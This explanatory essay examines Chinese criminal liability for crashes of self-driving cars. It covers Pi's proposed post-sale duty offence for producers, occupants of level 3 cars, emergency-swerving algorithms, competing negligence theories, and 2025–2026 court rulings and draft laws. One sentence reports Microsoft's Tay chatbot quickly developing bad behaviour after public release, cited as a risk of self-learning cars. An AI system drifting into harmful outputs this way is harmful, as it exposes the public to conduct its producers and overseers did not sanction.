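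The obvious charge is the traffic offence in Article 133 of the Criminal Law, which applies to someone who breaks the traffic rules and so causes a death, a serious injury or heavy property loss. It carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven if the offender flees. Pi argues that the producer has only built the car, and that the passengers neither control it nor have a duty to prevent accidents. It is harder to rule out the charge for an owner who skips the safety check before a trip, since the law requires drivers to make one. Pi answers that the check is part of driving. If skipping it were enough by itself, a careless bus inspector could be guilty of the offence.

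The other candidate is Article 146, on making or selling products that fail safety standards. In 2022 China had no safety standard for fully self-driving cars, and Pi doubted that the state could write a good one, because a strict standard would delay the cars and a lax one would be a "licence to kill". A producer could meet the lax standard, pay compensation for the deaths and treat the money as a business cost. Pi gave the example of the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could explode in some collisions. Ford knew this but calculated that a recall would cost far more than compensation.

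Even a well-judged standard would cover only the car as it left the factory. Pi expected cars to keep learning from traffic and perhaps to develop bad behavior, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did on its first day in public. A court would then struggle to trace a crash back to the producer's work. This argument is weaker than the others because it applies only to cars that change their own software on the road. Pi's remedy would forbid such changes, which would remove most of the difficulty.

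### The person in the driver's seat

Level 3 cars need someone who is ready to take over. Pi disagrees with scholars who describe this person as a driver, as a joint driver with the system, or as a supervisor of the system who may be negligent. Pi argues that failing to take control is an omission, whereas driving is an act, and that negligent supervision requires another person to supervise. In Pi's view, calling the occupant a driver makes a human take the blame for immature technology.

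Pi argues that the occupant has a duty to prevent accidents only where laws and regulations impose one, because a producer could otherwise use the sales contract to pass its own risk to the buyer. In 2022, only the rules for test drivers imposed such a duty in China. The police ministry had proposed adding one to the traffic law, but the proposal failed.

Pi also doubts that occupants can perform the duty. They can't predict when the system will fail, so they would have to judge the car by what they would do themselves, and would keep interrupting manoeuvres it could handle. When the car does signal for help, it is already in a situation it can't manage. Pi compares this to taking the reins from a coachman who is about to faint, and argues that anyone who doubts their ability to take over should be free to wait until the car has stopped. Pi even said that level 3 cars were suitable for experiments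 and training but not for general use.

In *論自動駕駛汽車使用者的刑事責任* (on the criminal responsibility of users of self-driving cars), Zhou Mingchuan (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University calls Pi's position too absolute. Zhou Mingchuan argues that a user who sees a child run into the road, and sees that the car shows no sign of braking, must stop the car, even at level 5. A user who deliberately lets it hit the child would be guilty of intentional homicide. This is hard to dispute when the user has seen the danger and can stop the car. But Zhou Mingchuan would also require every user to watch the road closely, which would remove much of the benefit of a self-driving car.

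### Algorithms that choose whom to hit

A car can't learn to handle emergencies by having accidents, so the producer has to program its response in advance. If the car swerves away from one person and kills another, the death follows from a decision the producer made earlier. Scholars have tried to justify such decisions on the grounds of necessity or permitted risk.

Necessity covers someone who harms one interest to save another from a present danger, such as a driver who hits a parked car to avoid a child. The German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend would extend the idea to programming. Under this approach, a producer may program a car to save the larger number of people and to choose at random between equal groups of outsiders. If the numbers inside and outside the car are equal, the occupants may choose to protect themselves. Pi objects that a producer writing software faces no present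 danger, has time to think, and can make money by selling a car that protects the buyer at the expense of everyone else.

Permitted risk is the doctrine that a useful activity is not criminal merely because it carries some danger, if people follow the rules for it. Another German scholar, Eric Hilgendorf, argues that selling a self-driving system breaches no duty of care if it kills only in very rare, unavoidable cases. Pi replied that serious crashes were becoming more common, and that producers would take most of the benefit while the public bore most of the harm. Pi also considers permitted risk a limit on negligence, whereas a producer chooses its emergency algorithm deliberately. This last argument is convincing when a program steers towards a pedestrian to save a passenger, but less so when a camera fails to recognise the pedestrian, since nobody chose that result.

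Pi thinks the state should set a standard that puts public safety first. Under this standard, a car in an emergency must not redirect the danger towards people on the pavement or vehicles driving normally in another lane, even to save its occupants. If every option would hurt some member of the public, it should stay in its lane and brake. The rule is simple enough to program and doesn't require cars to count victims, which Pi thinks they can't do reliably at an acceptable cost. A car heading for five people would therefore brake in its lane rather than swerve towards one.

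### A duty that continues after the sale

Traditionally, the producer is responsible for how a car is made and the driver for how it is used. Without a driver, nobody is responsible for how the car is used. Pi assigns that responsibility to the producer, which created the risk and can still control the car after selling it.

During production, the producer would have to meet the safety standard, including its rules for emergencies, and would be guilty under Article 146 if a substandard car had serious consequences. Meeting the standard would make production lawful, but the producer would also have a safety management duty for as long as people used the car. It would have to monitor the software, stop it from changing itself, and send out updates after testing and official review. It would also have to intervene remotely if a car was in serious danger or an occupant pressed an emergency button.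 A state regulator would examine the algorithms before and during use.

The new offence would be refusing to perform this duty in serious circumstances. Pi does not specify a penalty, and the threshold isn't quite settled. One passage requires serious consequences, while the conclusion requires only serious circumstances, which could include a grave danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

Huang Chenchen proposed a similar idea earlier in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (2020, on the criminal responsibility of producers of defective AI products). Huang also based a duty after sale on the producer's control through its servers, and the duty included disabling and repairing products remotely. But Huang would excuse a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, or if the user ignored a public warning. Pi's offence would need similar limits, since even a careful producer can't prevent every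 failure.

### A three-second warning

A level 3 car is driving itself on an expressway while its occupant reads messages. The system is slow to detect a stationary truck with a road worker beside it, and signals the occupant to take over only three seconds before impact. The occupant seizes the wheel and brakes, but the car kills the worker. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 83 metres in three seconds, roughly the distance an alert driver needs to react and stop on a dry road. Real warnings can be shorter. According to Zhou Mingchuan, the alarm in the 2018 Uber crash came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the victim.

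In Pi's view, the occupant was not driving before the alarm and so could not have committed the traffic offence then. The occupant became a driver after taking the wheel, but even normal skill could not have prevented the crash, so there was no crime. If the occupant had swerved and killed a second worker, Pi would apply Article 133 to the additional harm, with a lighter sentence because of the panic. A pure reflex would not be a crime.

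If the alarm had instead sounded thirty seconds before the crash and the occupant had kept reading, Pi would allow a conviction for negligently causing death. If the traffic law imposed a duty to take over, the charge would be the traffic offence instead. Zhou Mingchuan would convict more readily, even with three seconds' warning, because Zhou regards the person in a level 3 car as driving throughout. Reading messages would then be negligent if an ordinary driver watching the road would have seen the truck in time.

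The producer is not guilty under Article 133 as Pi reads it, because the producer did not drive the car. Under Pi's scheme, the first step would be to check whether the car met the safety standard. If the standard required the car to brake for stationary trucks and the car could not, Article 146 would apply.

If the car met the standard, the producer's liability would depend on what it did after the sale. If its records showed forty late alarms near parked trucks in the previous month and its managers decided not to change the software, there would be a strong case for the new offence. If this was the first such failure and the producer had monitored its cars properly, neither it nor the occupant would be guilty, and the worker's family would have to rely on compensation. The duty to intervene remotely makes no difference here because three seconds is too short for someone in a control room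 to understand the scene and act. It would matter more if the car had been weaving across lanes for several minutes.

### The parallel with network providers

Pi's proposed offence closely resembles Article 286-1, under which network providers can be guilty of refusing to perform their security duties. The 2022 article does not draw this parallel. Pi cites the general 2018 article on AI for the proposal.

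Besides sharing the word "refusing", both offences punish a company for failing to manage a risk while other people use its service or product, and neither requires the company to have wanted the harm. The duty is easier to justify for cars because the producer supplies the software that causes the crash and can change it on every car, whereas a video site has to deal with material that its users upload.

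Pi doesn't say whether the new offence would require a regulator's order first, as Article 286-1 does. If it did, the producer with forty late alarms would be innocent unless a regulator had noticed them and told it to act. If no order were required, the courts would need another way to tell a refusal from ordinary carelessness, such as proof that managers knew of the danger and chose to do nothing.

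### Ordinary negligence instead

Wei Chao of Soochow University thinks existing negligence law can cover the producer. In *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* (criminal responsibility for accidents caused by self-driving cars), Wei (2024) imagines a level 5 car that kills a pedestrian because its system can't distinguish the victim's white clothes from a bright sky. In Wei's view, the producer should have foreseen this problem because people often wear pale clothes. If a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the death, the producer was negligent, even if it could not have predicted this particular accident. Wei also would not excuse producers who can't explain their own software, because this would give those with the most complex systems the most protection from prosecution.

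Wei and Pi agree that the user of a self-driving car is usually innocent, but for different reasons. Pi sees no causal link between the user's conduct and the crash. Wei sees one, because the user starts the car and chooses the time and route, but thinks the user may rely on the producer's promise that the car obeys traffic rules.

Pi objected that producers can't foresee individual accidents, and that a vague fear of what a learning system might do is not enough to establish negligence. Wei's answer is convincing for a common type of failure, such as missing a pedestrian in white, but less convincing on what the producer should have known. Wei points out that Tesla soon improved its software after a fatal crash, and infers that it could have done so earlier. The quick repair shows that the technology was available, but not that a careful engineer would have thought of the problem before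 the crash.

The code does not extend the traffic offence or the offence of negligently causing death to companies, so prosecutors would have to find a guilty person among the many who worked on the car. Wei leaves open who that should be. Pi's offence could apply to the company itself if the legislature provided for this.

Wei and Pi also disagree about safety standards. Wei accepts permitted risk as a defence if the producer proves that its development and manufacturing met every standard, but for Pi this proof settles the question of liability only for the production stage. The forty late alarms came after the sale, so Pi's scheme deals with them more directly.

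But Wei sets a limit on permitted risk. In a second example, the system mistakes a dark-skinned pedestrian for the road surface. Wei cites research in which detection rates were 5 per cent lower for people with darker skin. Wei argues that cars with such a bias should in principle stay off the road, even if the producer has tried to remove it, because the law would otherwise protect some people's lives less than others'.

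In *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (the theory of negligence in the age of AI), Zhou Guangquan (2026) of Tsinghua University also works within negligence, asking whether the people who designed and made a product could control its risks. They should collect information about possible dangers and build in reasonable safeguards, using the technology of the time. On this account, negligence requires foresight more specific than a feeling of unease, but not a prediction of the actual accident. This standard partly answers Pi's objection. Zhou Guangquan keeps permitted risk and the principle of reliance to prevent liability for negligence from extending too far.

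Zhou Mingchuan takes the opposite view of producers, arguing that they should be criminally liable only for intentionally making or selling substandard products, because they know only that their cars will have some rate of accidents. That rule would protect a producer who carelessly overlooked an obvious danger, which is hard to defend when the occupant can do so little. Negligence as Wei and Zhou Guangquan describe it is better suited to mistakes in design. Pi's offence would still be useful for dangers that the producer discovers later.

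### Chinese rules in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 article is Pi's most recent writing on AI that is easy to find. Chinese courts have since dealt mainly with driver assistance. In September 2025 a drunk man used an illegal gadget to evade his car's monitoring system and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. An Ranran (2026) reports in *读懂最高法新规* (understanding the Supreme People's Court's new rules) that a court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court made this a guiding case in February 2026, establishing that a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver. This agrees with Pi's treatment of levels 1 and 2.

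These rules affect many cases. Chinese courts handled more than 43,000 first-instance prosecutions for traffic accidents and over 230,000 for dangerous driving in 2025, according to Cao (2026), in *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability*.

In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first general document on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Its rules on cars mostly concern compensation. If a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's fault together cause harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer. Courts can also order companies to hand over driving data, which would help establish when an alarm sounded. On criminal law, the Supreme People's Court (2026) told judges to treat innovative work on AI cautiously and to punish only what the law already makes a crime. This makes it harder to extend existing offences to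 producers and strengthens Pi's case for leaving the matter to the legislature.

A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by early August 2026 China had also published its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and 4 systems. Pi's point that there was no standard to apply is therefore becoming weaker, at least for cars with these systems, and Article 146 may become more useful.

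In August 2026, the legislature first considered a larger change, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on self-driving cars. Wu Wei (2026) describes the draft in *道路交通安全法拟修订* (the Road Traffic Safety Law is to be revised). If a car breaks the traffic rules while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the system had nothing to do with it. The company would also have to keep its cars safe on the road and prevent anyone from switching on the system outside the conditions it was designed for.

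Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, explained the reasoning in Liu Yan's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (drawing a safety red line for automated driving, 2026). Zheng said that rules based on a driver's fault no longer work when the system is driving. Pi had made much the same argument four years earlier. But the draft deals with traffic violations and leaves the Criminal Law unchanged, so it would not create the offence Pi proposed. In *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), NPC Observer expected the legislature to pass the draft after three readings. If the final law also required occupants to take over when the car alerted them, then on Pi's analysis those who could but didn't might be guilty under Article 133.
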